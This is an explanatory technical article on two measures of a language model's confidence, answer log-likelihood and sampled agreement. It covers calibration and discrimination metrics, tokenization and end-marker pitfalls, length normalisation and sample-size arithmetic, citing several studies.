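# Answer log-likelihood and sampled agreement as measures of a language model's confidence

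## The two measures and how a confidence score is judged

Answer log-likelihood and sampled agreement are two ways to measure how confident a language model is in an answer. The first is based on the probability that the model assigns to a fixed answer. The second is based on how often the model's answers match when it is asked the same question many times. These measures are useful because a model writes wrong answers as fluently as right ones, and someone has to decide which to act on. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) describes one arrangement, in which software acts on every answer that scores above a threshold and a person reviews the rest.

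### From tokens to the probability of an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that sum to one. Each is the probability that a particular token comes next, which is different from the probability that an answer is true. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) sets out the arithmetic in full.

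Take the question "What is the capital of Australia?" Suppose the vocabulary splits "Canberra" into "Can" and "berra", and suppose the model gives "Can" a probability of 0.72 after the question, and "berra" 0.99 after the question plus "Can". (These figures are invented.) The product rule of probability then gives the whole answer 0.72 × 0.99, or about 0.71. For an answer with tokens t₁ to tₘ after a prompt x, the rule is:

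P(t₁ … tₘ | x) = P(t₁ | x) × P(t₂ | x, t₁) × … × P(tₘ | x, t₁ … tₘ₋₁)

Every factor is at most 1, so long answers have tiny probabilities. Software therefore adds the logarithms of the factors instead of multiplying the factors themselves. For "Canberra", this gives −0.33 − 0.01 = −0.34. Many evaluations also normalise for length.

A model can go through that formula in two modes. In one, called teacher forcing, someone else supplies the tokens. The term comes from training recurrent neural networks, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time. *Professor Forcing* (Lamb, Goyal and colleagues, 2016) traces it to *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks* (Williams and Zipser, 1989). At each training step, the network receives the true previous token, whatever its own guess was, which keeps it close to the true sequence. The same procedure can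 also measure probabilities without any training. One feeds in the question followed by "Canberra" and reads the probability of each answer token at its own position, and the model generates nothing.

The other mode is sampling, which Lamb and colleagues call free-running. The model draws a token at random according to its next-token probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. They point out that small errors can compound because the model conditions on its own earlier output, which may come to differ from anything in its training data. The probabilities themselves do not depend on the mode. If the sampler does not alter the distribution, a free-running model begins its reply with the tokens of "Canberra" with exactly the probability computed under teacher forcing.

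Most samplers have a temperature setting, T, which divides the logits before the softmax. This raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Three tokens with probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 become 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02 at T = 0.5, and 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20 at T = 2. At T = 1, the probabilities don't change. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

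### The two measures and their origins

The answer likelihood is the probability that a model assigns to one fixed answer string after a prompt, computed by teacher forcing. In the example, it is 0.71 for "Canberra". The agreement rate is the share of sampled answers that match a given answer, so if 17 of 20 sampled replies name Canberra, it is 0.85. With only 20 samples, chance could explain part of the difference between 0.71 and 0.85. Wording could explain more, since a reply that begins "It's Canberra" counts toward the agreement rate but not toward the likelihood of "Canberra" alone.

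Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, computed both measures on the same task. An activation oracle is a language model that describes another model's internal activations in words, and theirs had to name a word that the other model was hiding. They calculated one score by multiplying the probabilities of the answer word's tokens in a greedy reply, and another by sampling twenty answers and taking the share that matched the most frequent one.

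Both measures differ from stated confidence, which is a figure the model writes as part of its output. For one pair of answers from an oracle in that study, one right and one wrong, the written figure was 100% for both, while agreement over twenty samples was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. Both measures also differ from P(True), which is the probability of the token "True" when the prompt shows the model an answer and asks whether it is correct.

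Both measures started out as ways to score better on tests. Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, used likelihood on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." They replaced "it" with each candidate in turn and chose the one that made the sentence more probable. A variant that generally worked better scored only the words after the candidate, comparing the probability of "is too big" when "the trophy" replaced "it" with its probability when "the suitcase" did. An ensemble of fourteen models answered 63.7% of 273 such questions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing and 52.8% for the best earlier system.

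Two years later, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, applied likelihood ranking to multiple-choice tests in general. The prompt contained solved examples followed by an unsolved one, and the option with the highest likelihood, usually per token, counted as the model's answer. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), likelihood scoring is more common for evaluation during pretraining, when models do not yet have a question-and-answer format, while after later training stages evaluators usually check a generated answer against the reference.

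Ranking answers by likelihood only requires the right option to score above the others on the same question, whether its probability is 0.6 or 0.0006. To read the likelihood as a confidence, we also need its values to be comparable across questions.

Agreement has a similar history. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) prompted models to write out reasoning before a final answer, sampled 40 responses per question and kept the most frequent final answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. In additional experiments, they found that the share of samples agreeing with the most frequent answer was highly correlated with accuracy on GSM8K, and suggested that low agreement could be used to flag answers in which the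 model has little confidence. They sampled at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the model, which sharpens the model's distribution. Teacher forcing on the unmodified probabilities would therefore not reproduce their agreement rates, even for one-token answers.

### Calibration and discrimination

To be a good confidence score, either number must meet two requirements. One is calibration, which means that confidence matches observed accuracy. For example, 80% of the answers that get 80% confidence should be right. The other is discrimination, which means that right answers should get higher scores than wrong ones.

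Calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones are different properties, and a confidence score can have one without the other. Suppose a model answers 81% of a set of questions correctly, and a program assigns a confidence of 0.81 to every answer. These scores are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help a reviewer with time to check one answer in five decide which ones to check. Conversely, scoring every right answer 0.02 and every wrong answer 0.01 separates them perfectly, but the scores are badly calibrated because the answers given a 2% probability of being correct are all correct.

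To illustrate the usual metrics, here are six invented answers to questions about capital cities, each with an agreement rate from twenty samples.

| Country | Answer | Confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Ottawa | 0.95 | yes |
| Australia | Canberra | 0.85 | yes |
| Turkey | Istanbul | 0.75 | no |
| Brazil | Brasília | 0.65 | yes |
| Nigeria | Lagos | 0.35 | no |
| Myanmar | Yangon | 0.15 | no |

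The expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by confidence, takes the absolute gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. With the bins split at 0.5, the upper bin holds four answers with a mean confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.75, a gap of 0.05. The lower bin holds two answers with a mean confidence of 0.25 and an accuracy of zero, a gap of 0.25. The ECE is 4/6 × 0.05 + 2/6 × 0.25, or about 0.12.

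That figure depends on the bins. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) lists this sensitivity among the metric's known weaknesses. The toy set exaggerates the effect, since with ten equal bins each answer falls in its own bin and the ECE of the same six scores rises to 0.30. With thousands of answers the effect is smaller but does not disappear, so ECEs from studies that used different bins are not strictly comparable.

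AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It equals the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher confidence than a random incorrect one, with ties counting as half. The three correct and three incorrect answers make nine pairs. The correct answer has the higher score in every pair except one, where Istanbul, which is incorrect, scores 0.75 and Brasília, which is correct, scores 0.65. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Giving all six answers a confidence of 0.5 would produce an ECE of zero, better than that of the real scores, but an AUROC of 0.5.

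The Brier score covers both properties at once. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and an incorrect one as 0, and lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule: a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probability, and so has no incentive to shade it. The six answers score 0.14, against 0.25 for the constant. A standard decomposition shows where the difference comes from:

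Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability here is an error, the square of the gap that ECE measures, so lower is better. Resolution measures how far the accuracy in each bin lies from the overall accuracy, and higher is better. Uncertainty is a × (1 − a), where a is the overall accuracy, so no confidence score can change it. For the two bins above, reliability is 0.02, resolution is 0.13 and uncertainty is 0.25, with a small remainder from variation inside the bins. The constant score has zero reliability error and zero resolution, so its Brier score equals the uncertainty, 0.25.

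### What rescaling can repair

Bad calibration is often easy to fix. Given some answers already marked right or wrong, one can fit an increasing function that maps each raw score to a better-calibrated one. Platt scaling, for example, converts the score to log-odds, applies a linear function with a fitted slope and intercept, and converts back. On the toy set, lowering the top four scores by 0.05 each and changing the bottom two to 0.02 and 0.01 reduces the two-bin ECE from 0.12 to 0.005, though a map fitted this closely to six answers would do worse on new ones. The AUROC stays at 8/9 because an increasing function preserves the order of the scores. No such function can put Brasília's 0.65 above Istanbul's 0.75, so correcting that pair requires different information about the answers.

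Two other common methods fit this description less exactly. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, so it can merge neighbouring scores into ties but cannot reverse their order. Temperature scaling divides the logits by one fitted constant, as temperature does in sampling. It does not change the top answer to any question, but with more than two options it can change which of two questions gets the higher confidence.

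Alves and Vermeersch tested real answers from a small model with two billion parameters. They scored 10,705 answers, nearly all to reading-comprehension questions, and 81% were correct. When the model wrote its own confidence, the ECE looked respectable at 0.07, but the AUROC was 0.57. The written numbers took only eight distinct values and clustered near the overall accuracy, much like the lazy program's 0.81. The researchers also trained a linear classifier to predict correctness from the model's internal state. Its ECE was 0.22, three times worse, but its AUROC was 0.88. Its Brier score was 0.16, the same as a constant's, because its calibration error cancelled its resolution. Platt scaling then cut the classifier's ECE to 0.006 and its Brier score to 0.09 without changing its AUROC. The written confidence had no comparable resolution to recover, and its Brier score stayed at 0.15.

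After the same recalibration, every score in their comparison had an ECE of 0.020 or less, so nearly all the remaining difference between methods was in discrimination. A method's raw ECE therefore matters little when marked answers are available to fit the map, but it matters much more when they are not.

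## Scoring a fixed answer in one pass

Computing an answer likelihood takes only a few lines of code. A clear version appears in the *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (Marques, Cesar and colleagues, 2026), whose software scores answers to single-digit additions such as "3 + 5 =". It works as follows:

1. Convert the prompt to tokens, convert the answer to tokens, and join the two lists.
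2. Run the model once over the joined list. This produces a row of logits at every position, with one logit for each token in the vocabulary.
3. Apply the log-softmax to each row, which turns the logits into log-probabilities.
4. For each answer token, go to the row at the position just before it and pick out the log-probability of that token.
5. Add up these log-probabilities.

One pass is enough because the model computes the row at each position from only the tokens up to that position. The row at the last prompt token is the distribution for the first answer token, the row at the first answer token is the distribution for the second, and so on. Since all the tokens are already known, the model can compute these rows in parallel. During generation, the model has to produce each token before it can compute the next row.

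It is easy to make an off-by-one error in step 4, because the row at a token's position holds the prediction for the next token. Code that omits this shift would score "berra" by the probability that a second "berra" follows "Canberra".

The procedure works for any answer, including one the model would never write. Marques and colleagues score every whole number from 2 to 36 as an answer to each of 81 additions, which takes 2,835 passes per model.

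Scoring a fixed answer in one pass gives one probability per token. In their survey of uncertainty measures, *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) distinguish these token-level probabilities from the sequence-level probability of a whole output. Getting a sequence-level probability from the token-level ones involves several choices, some of which change the result a lot.

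### Spaces and end markers

Many tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it, so " Canberra" and "Canberra" become different tokens. After a prompt that ends in "Answer:", text normally continues with a space. If the scored answer lacks that space, the program measures the probability of "Answer:Canberra", and the unusual spacing lowers the score even if the model is confident that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

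Marques and colleagues put the space in the answer. They also tokenize the prompt and the answer separately, when fine-tuning a model and when measuring it, so the boundary always falls in the same place. Tokenizing the joined text can create a token that straddles the boundary, and then no set of tokens corresponds exactly to the answer.

To compute P(True), *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) ends the prompt with a space after "Answer:" and adds up the probabilities of several one-token versions of "True", including uppercase versions and ones with a leading space. This is practical for a word with a handful of spellings but much harder for longer answers, where probability can split among many wordings of the same answer, a problem known as surface form competition.

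The end of the answer needs as much care as the beginning. The product of an answer's token probabilities is the probability that the output *begins* with those tokens, whatever comes next. Suppose the question is "Which US state is Buffalo in?" and the model gives " New" a probability of 0.80, followed by " York" at 0.95. Suppose also that the probability of a line break is 0.01 after " New" and 0.90 after " New York". (These figures are invented.)

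| Answer | Without an end marker | With a line break as end marker |
|---|---|---|
| New | 0.80 | 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.008 |
| New York | 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76 | 0.76 × 0.90 = 0.684 |

Without the marker, the score of "New" includes the probability of "New York", "New Jersey" and "New Mexico", so "New" outranks all of them. Each further token multiplies the score by at most 1, so a string can never score lower than a longer string that starts with the same tokens.

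Marques and colleagues had this problem with the answers 2 and 20, because some tokenizers split 20 into two digits, and the score for 2 then includes the probability of 20. They now append a line break to every answer and include its token in the score. This makes the candidates mutually exclusive, and the score becomes the probability that the model writes exactly this answer and then stops.

An end marker works well only if the model tends to end its answers with it. The toolkit's fine-tuned models were trained on answers that all end in a line break, so they lose little probability at the marker. A chat model might write "New York." with a full stop, or go on to explain, so it would lose probability at the line break even if it were certain of the state. The special token that ends a chat model's turn may work better, though a model that tends to explain its answers will lose probability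 there too.

### Which tokens count as the answer

The answer is often only a small part of what the model writes. In their comparison of confidence scores, Alves and Vermeersch had Google's gemma-2-2b-it reply in JSON, a structured text format, with one field for a short answer and another for a one-sentence explanation. They then ran a separate teacher-forced pass over the prompt and the reply, and took the geometric mean of the token probabilities. This score had an AUROC of 0.80 over the answer field alone and 0.64 over the whole reply.

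About four-fifths of the tokens in a reply belonged to the explanation or to the format, such as brackets and field names. The format tokens would not change the ranking if all replies had the same length and the same number of format tokens, and if those tokens always had the same probabilities, because every average would then shift in the same way. But explanations vary in length and wording, and a correct answer can come with an oddly worded explanation. The study did not measure how much each of these contributed to the drop.

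A system for analysing sports broadcasts shows a similar contrast between fields. In *Native Association*, Dmitriev and Liba (2026) fine-tuned a model with 0.77 billion parameters to describe every player in an image as one sequence of tokens, with fields for position, team and jersey number. The likelihood of the jersey-number field separated correct from incorrect readings with an AUROC of 0.879, while the likelihood of the four position tokens had an AUROC of 0.507, close to chance. Keeping only the half of the readings with the highest jersey-number likelihoods raised precision from 0.71 to 0.96. Averaging the two likelihoods would have combined a useful confidence score with one that was nearly uninformative.

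The table compares the answer-field score with the confidence that gemma-2-2b-it wrote about its own answers. The last column gives the largest share of answers a system could accept while keeping 90% of the accepted answers correct.

| Score | ECE | Resolution | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score after Platt scaling | Accepted at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the answer field | 0.11 | 0.051 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 72% |
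| Written confidence | 0.07 | 0.012 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0% |

The written confidence has a lower ECE than the likelihood, but the likelihood has about four times the resolution, and Platt scaling reduced its ECE to about 0.01. When marked answers are available to fit the scaling, the likelihood is clearly more useful.

Its advantage has limits. At a 95% accuracy target, a system using the likelihood could accept only 15% of the answers, compared with 62% for the classifier that Alves and Vermeersch trained on the model's internal state. On six other question-answering datasets, where the model was right 65% of the time, compared with 81% on the main test set, the likelihood's average AUROC fell to 0.73, and the share of answers accepted at 90% accuracy fell to 1.5%. For the 164 questions in the main test set that covered common misconceptions and had no passage to read, the confidence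 interval for the likelihood's AUROC extended to chance.

### Probabilities under a grammar

Both systems used a grammar to constrain the text they generated. At each step, software sets to zero the probability of every token that would break the format, then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. This guarantees valid output, but it can inflate the confidence.

Suppose a field allows only digits, and the model gives 0.10 to "7", 0.05 to "1" and 0.85 to words such as "unreadable". Masking the words raises the probability of "7" to 0.67. If the grammar allowed only "7", its probability would be 1, whatever the model had computed. The full-vocabulary probability of 0.10 still reflects the 0.85 that the model gave to words.

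For this reason, both teams recomputed the probabilities without the mask by teacher forcing the finished output. Dmitriev and Liba report that this extra pass takes about 150 milliseconds, a tenth of the time generation takes.

A masked probability can still be useful at a single step. The figure of 0.67 is the probability of "7" given that the next token is a digit. Over several steps, however, the product of masked probabilities is generally not the probability of the answer given that the whole output is valid. The mask removes only the tokens that are illegal at the current step, so it doesn't lower a digit's probability even if the model would nearly always follow that digit with an illegal token.

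Even with the mask removed from the scores, the grammar can still affect them, because a field's score depends on earlier tokens that the grammar may have forced. When Dmitriev and Liba switched the grammar off, the same model repeated a start token until it reached the limit of 1,024 tokens, without describing a single player. The model's top choice for the opening was therefore a token that the grammar forbids. An unmasked score over the entire sequence would include the low probability of the required opening. A score over the jersey number alone leaves out the opening tokens, but it is still a probability given that forced opening.

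### Three ways to combine the tokens

Let an answer a have m tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₘ, each computed after the prompt x and the answer tokens before it. The answer log-likelihood, or summed score, is:

log P(a | x) = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₘ

The length-normalised likelihood divides this sum by the number of tokens before undoing the logarithm, which gives the geometric mean of the probabilities:

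G(a | x) = exp[(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₘ) / m]

The candidate-normalised likelihood divides the answer's likelihood by the total for a fixed list of K candidates:

C(a | x) = P(a | x) / [P(a₁ | x) + P(a₂ | x) + … + P(a_K | x)]

Applying a softmax to the candidates' summed scores gives exactly the same result, and many programs compute it that way.

These formulas can rank two answers differently. Suppose answer A is a single token with probability 0.40, and answer B is three tokens with probabilities 0.30, 0.99 and 0.98.

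| Score | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.40 | 0.30 × 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.291 |
| Length-normalised likelihood | 0.40 | 0.291^(1/3) = 0.663 |
| Candidate-normalised likelihood, with only A and B on the list | 0.579 | 0.421 |

The plain likelihood ranks A first. It is the actual probability of a string, or of a complete answer if the tokens include an end marker. Using it as a measure of confidence assumes that the exact string matters. Each extra token can only lower the score, so a full name tends to score below a short one. If an answer can be phrased in ten ways, its probability is split among them, and the score counts only one.

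The geometric mean ranks B first. It assumes that average token probabilities are comparable between answers of different lengths, which is attractive when a list mixes one-word options with whole sentences. But B's second and third tokens may only complete a name that the first token had already settled. They add almost no evidence that B is right, yet they raise its score from 0.30 to 0.663. The model can give at most one of these answers, but the scores of A and B now add up to 1.06, so they cannot both be probabilities. Marques and colleagues also object that a per-token mean is not the probability of any event. They used one in an earlier version of their toolkit to offset differences in length, and replaced it with the end marker.

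The geometric mean also depends on the tokenizer. If another model encoded B as a single token with a probability of 0.291, B would score 0.291 and A would come first under both formulas.

Candidate normalisation assumes that the list contains the right answer and that all the scores being compared use the same list. Adding an answer with a likelihood of 0.20 to the list would lower A's score from 0.579 to 0.449, with no change in the model. The normalised scores also don't show how small the original likelihoods were. Two candidates with likelihoods of 0.0006 and 0.0002 get scores of 0.75 and 0.25, although the model would hardly ever write either. Marques and colleagues therefore use one list for every model and every question. The list includes the numbers from 19 to 36, which cannot be the sum of two single digits, so they can also report how much probability goes to impossible answers.

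Length and candidate normalisation are often combined. Phalod compared candidate normalisation with and without length normalisation, using five models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters and two multiple-choice tests. ARC-Challenge has difficult reasoning and knowledge questions, and TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions. Phalod scored each option by its total log-likelihood or its per-token average, applied a softmax over the options, and took the top option's share as the confidence. The total gave a higher AUROC than the average in eight of the ten combinations of model and test. The exceptions were the smallest and the largest model on TruthfulQA.

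The largest gap came from a Qwen model with seven billion parameters on ARC-Challenge, where the AUROC was 0.753 with the sum and 0.555 with the average. With a tolerated error rate of 20%, the system could answer 68% of the questions using the sum and 3% using the average. These comparisons are imperfect because the two rules sometimes choose different options, and Phalod judged each rule on its own choices.

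This is probably partly because averaging shrinks the differences between options before the softmax. If two ten-token options have summed scores of −10 and −15, the softmax gives the better one 0.993. Their per-token averages are −1.0 and −1.5, which give it only 0.62. For two one-token options with the same summed scores, averaging would leave the confidence at 0.993. Confidence computed from averages therefore varies with the length of the options, even when the summed scores are the same.

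For very short answers, it barely matters how the token probabilities are combined into one score. Dmitriev and Liba tried the geometric mean, the arithmetic mean and the lowest token probability on jersey numbers, which have one or two tokens, and found no important difference.

### Generated answers and supplied answers

The same code can score an answer the model has just written or one that someone else supplies, but the two scores should be interpreted differently.

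Alves and Vermeersch scored answers that the model had written itself with greedy decoding. Such an answer is in the model's preferred wording or close to it, so a low likelihood suggests that other tokens also had substantial probability. The score applies to the answer the system is about to use, which is what a reviewer needs, but it doesn't identify the alternatives or their likelihoods. An answer with a likelihood of 0.40 might have a close rival at 0.39, or its rivals might all be below 0.01.

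The program supplied the options and compared their scores, so Phalod's models wrote no answers and the alternatives were known in advance. This makes candidate normalisation possible but makes a low score harder to interpret. The model might assign a higher probability to a different answer, or to the same answer in different words. For example, a model that would write "Canberra" will assign a tiny likelihood to "the Commonwealth's capital, Canberra".

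Scoring a supplied answer is also the only way to learn what probability the model gives to an answer it does not write, such as the correct answer to a question it gets wrong. Marques and colleagues rely on this when they fine-tune models on false sums, because they need the probabilities of both the false answer and the true one from the same model.

A threshold chosen for generated answers shouldn't be reused for supplied ones, because greedy decoding raises the scores of generated answers, while a supplied answer can contain a token of any probability. The text before the answer can also differ. If a model writes reasoning first and the program scores only the final answer, the result is the probability of that answer given that reasoning.

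### Why the most probable output is a measure of uncertainty

So far, the only reasons to use the likelihood of a generated answer have been that it is convenient and separates right from wrong answers fairly well. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) derives this measure from the theory of proper scoring rules, which include the Brier score.

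A scoring rule S(p, y) sets a penalty for a distribution p when the outcome turns out to be y. To turn it into a measure of a model's uncertainty, let the model's own outputs be the outcomes and take the average penalty:

U(x) = the expected value of S(p, y), with y drawn from p(y | x)

The average penalty is smaller when nearly all the probability lies on one output than when it spreads over many. This is because a concentrated distribution predicts its own samples well.

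The usual choice of S is the logarithmic score, −log p(y | x). Its average is the Shannon entropy of the model's outputs:

U(x) = −Σ p(y | x) log p(y | x)

The entropy is a sum over every possible output. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ strings of just five tokens, so researchers estimate the entropy from a sample of outputs.

Aichberger and colleagues replace the logarithmic score with the zero-one score. Let y* be the most probable output. The penalty is 0 if the sampled output is y* and 1 if it is anything else. The model produces y* with probability p(y* | x), so the average penalty is:

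U(x) = 0 × p(y* | x) + 1 × [1 − p(y* | x)] = 1 − p(y* | x)

The uncertainty now depends on the likelihood of a single output. For numerical convenience, the paper uses −log p(y* | x), which ranks questions in the same order as the previous expression because both fall as p(y* | x) rises. This quantity is the min-entropy, the smallest value of −log p(y | x) over all outputs. It never exceeds the Shannon entropy, which is the average of those values.

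The zero-one score depends only on the probability of the top output. A model that divides its probability equally between two answers has an entropy of 0.69, while a model that gives 0.5 to one answer and 0.01 to each of fifty others has an entropy of 2.65. Both have a min-entropy of 0.69 because they would produce their top answer equally often. Someone who wants to know how many other answers the model might give would need the entropy.

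U(x) captures only part of a model's uncertainty. In their full derivation, Aichberger and colleagues apply the scoring rule to the unknown true model and average over all possible settings of the model's parameters, weighted by how well the training data support each setting. The average penalty is the sum of U(x) and a second term that measures how far the given model may differ from the true one. They set the second term aside, as most work in the field does, because nobody can compute this average for a model with billions of parameters. U(x) alone is a principled measure of how concentrated the model's own outputs are, so it will be low when a model repeats a falsehood it has firmly learned.

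### Greedy decoding and the case against length normalisation

Finding y* exactly would mean searching all possible outputs. Aichberger and colleagues approximate it by greedy decoding and call the resulting measure G-NLL, for greedy negative log-likelihood:

G-NLL = −Σₜ log max p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The model writes one answer, choosing the most probable token in the vocabulary at each position t. The program then adds up the negative log-probabilities of those tokens.

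Greedy decoding can miss the most probable output, y*. Suppose the first token is "The" with probability 0.6 or "Canberra" with probability 0.4, and the most probable completion has probability 0.5 after "The" and 0.9 after "Canberra". Greedy decoding starts with "The" and produces an output with probability 0.30, although the best output starting with "Canberra" has probability 0.36. The greedy output can't be more probable than y*, so G-NLL either equals the min-entropy or overestimates it.

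Aichberger and colleagues tested how often greedy decoding finds the most probable output, using artificial distributions small enough to search completely, with vocabularies of 20 or 100 tokens and outputs two to four tokens long. Greedy decoding found it in every setting but one, where keeping the two best partial outputs at each step was enough. This is encouraging, but it may not hold for real models, whose vocabularies are about a thousand times larger and whose answers are often longer.

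They also prove that a few samples can be enough to get close to the maximum log-likelihood, while estimating the entropy may take many more. If half of the total probability lies on outputs whose log-likelihood is close to the maximum, five samples will include at least one of those outputs 97% of the time. For the entropy, they use Hoeffding's inequality, a general guarantee. If log-likelihoods range from −20 to 0, it requires about 2,950 samples to estimate the entropy to within 0.5 with 95% confidence. This guarantee covers the worst case, so fewer samples will often be enough, but the difference helps explain why a single greedy answer can do about as well as ten samples.

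Aichberger and colleagues argue against normalising this measure for length. Their derivation uses the probability of an output, not its geometric mean, but their main argument is practical. Most tokens in an answer are easy to predict, and the few improbable ones carry most of the information about uncertainty, so averaging reduces their influence. Answer B above has one doubtful token at 0.30 and two nearly certain ones. In a full-sentence version with the same doubtful token and nine others at 0.99, the likelihood would barely change, from 0.291 to 0.274. The geometric mean would rise from 0.663 to 0.879, making the same doubt look much smaller in the longer sentence.

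They compared G-NLL with and without length normalisation for six models on three question-answering datasets. AUROC was higher without normalisation in all 18 comparisons. The difference was usually about 0.01 or less for short phrases, but often larger for full sentences. For example, the pretrained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model had an AUROC of 0.649 without normalisation and 0.532 with it.

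The dilution argument fits this pattern, but answer length could also explain it. The summed score falls as an answer gets longer, so if a model's longer answers are also wrong more often, length itself would help the sum separate right answers from wrong ones. The comparison does not distinguish between these two effects. It also does not show what happens after isolating the few tokens that contain the fact, as Alves and Vermeersch did, which removes much of the padding before averaging.

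Aichberger and colleagues point out that the same derivation works for meanings as well as strings. Grouping outputs by meaning and applying the zero-one score to the groups gives an uncertainty of 1 minus the probability of the most probable meaning. That probability is a sum over many strings, and a single greedy output supplies only one term. Estimating the sum generally takes several outputs, and the simplest estimate is the share of samples that give the most common answer.

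## Sampling many answers and counting agreement

Sampling many responses lets one estimate how often a model reaches a given answer, regardless of wording. Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, use the self-consistency method of Wang and colleagues. They sample n responses at a temperature above zero, extract each final answer (for example, by searching for the text after "The answer is"), and group matching answers. Their measure of confidence is the largest group's share of the samples.

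Lyu and colleagues drew 40 responses per question. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) drew 20 for most models, but only 5 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 3 for DeepSeek-R1. With three samples, the largest group of agreeing answers can only have a share of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so thresholds of 0.7 and 0.9 have the same effect.

### How many samples are enough

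Let p be the probability that a response gives a particular answer. Score each response 1 if it gives that answer and 0 if it doesn't. The mean score is p. Because 0 and 1 equal their own squares, the mean squared score is also p, so the variance of one score is p − p², or p(1 − p). The variances of independent samples add up, so the number of matches has a variance of np(1 − p). Dividing the count by n divides its variance by n²:

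variance of the agreement rate = p(1 − p) / n

The standard error is the square root of this variance. For p = 0.7, it is 0.145 with 10 samples, 0.102 with 20 and 0.046 with 100. With 10 samples, the range within two standard errors of 0.7 is 0.41 to 0.99. Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples.

This noise adds p(1 − p)/n to the expected Brier score. For p = 0.7, going from 5 samples to 20 lowers the score by about 0.03, while going from 20 to 40 lowers it by only 0.005. Lyu and colleagues found a similar pattern with GPT-3.5-turbo. Brier scores usually levelled off after 15 to 20 samples, and 3 to 5 samples were much better than one.

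The formula assumes that the answer was chosen before counting. Self-consistency uses the same samples to pick the answer and to score it, which makes the score too high on average. If a model gives each of two answers with probability 0.5, the more common answer in ten samples has an average share of 0.62. To avoid this bias, one can choose the answer separately, for instance by greedy decoding, and then count the samples that match it.

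Sampling provides little information about rare answers. An answer with a probability of 0.001 is missing from 1,000 samples with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If an answer never appears in n samples, its probability could still be as high as about 3/n. This is the value of p at which zero matches would have a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If none of twenty samples matches an answer, that only shows that the model's probability of giving the answer is probably below 0.15. Teacher forcing can measure a probability of 0.001 in one pass, though only for one wording of the answer. This difference matters when asking whether a model can know an answer that it never gives.

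### Entropy, gaps and similarity

Like the likelihood of the top answer, the agreement rate ignores how the rest of the distribution is spread. Lyu and colleagues compare it with two scores that use more of the distribution. One is the gap between the shares of the two most common answers. The other is based on entropy. If there are k distinct answers with shares p₁ to p_k, it is:

1 − [−(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_k log p_k) / log k]

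They illustrate the difference with two distributions over ten answers, both of which give the top answer a share of 0.50. The scores below follow from their formulas.

| | One close rival | Nine small rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of the other answers | 0.49, and 0.01 split among eight | 0.50 split among nine |
| Agreement rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Entropy-based score | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Gap between first and second | 0.01 | 0.44 |

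The entropy-based score is higher for the distribution whose top two answers are close, because those two answers hold nearly all the probability. But the gap between the top two answers is larger in the other distribution, where every other answer is much less likely than the first. The gap is therefore more useful than the entropy for judging whether another round of sampling would change the top answer.

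Dividing by log k has the odd effect of giving a score of zero both to an even split between two answers and to forty samples that all differ. In tests on eleven models, none of the three scores was best for every model, and the three usually had similar Brier scores.

These scores need answers that either match or don't. For summaries or computer code, exact matches are rare, so researchers often average similarities instead. In *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) take the confidence in response j to be its average similarity to the other responses:

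confidence in yⱼ = [sum of s(yⱼ, yₖ) over all k ≠ j] / (n − 1)

Here, s runs from 0 to 1. If s is 1 for matching answers and 0 for all others, this is the agreement rate among the other samples.

The method works only if correct responses tend to resemble the other samples more than incorrect ones do. Xiao and colleagues tested this on eight datasets for question answering, summarisation and writing database queries, and it held on average in all eight. Using the geometric mean instead of the arithmetic mean made little difference. The AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.85 on a set of conversational questions and stayed at 0.80 on trivia questions.

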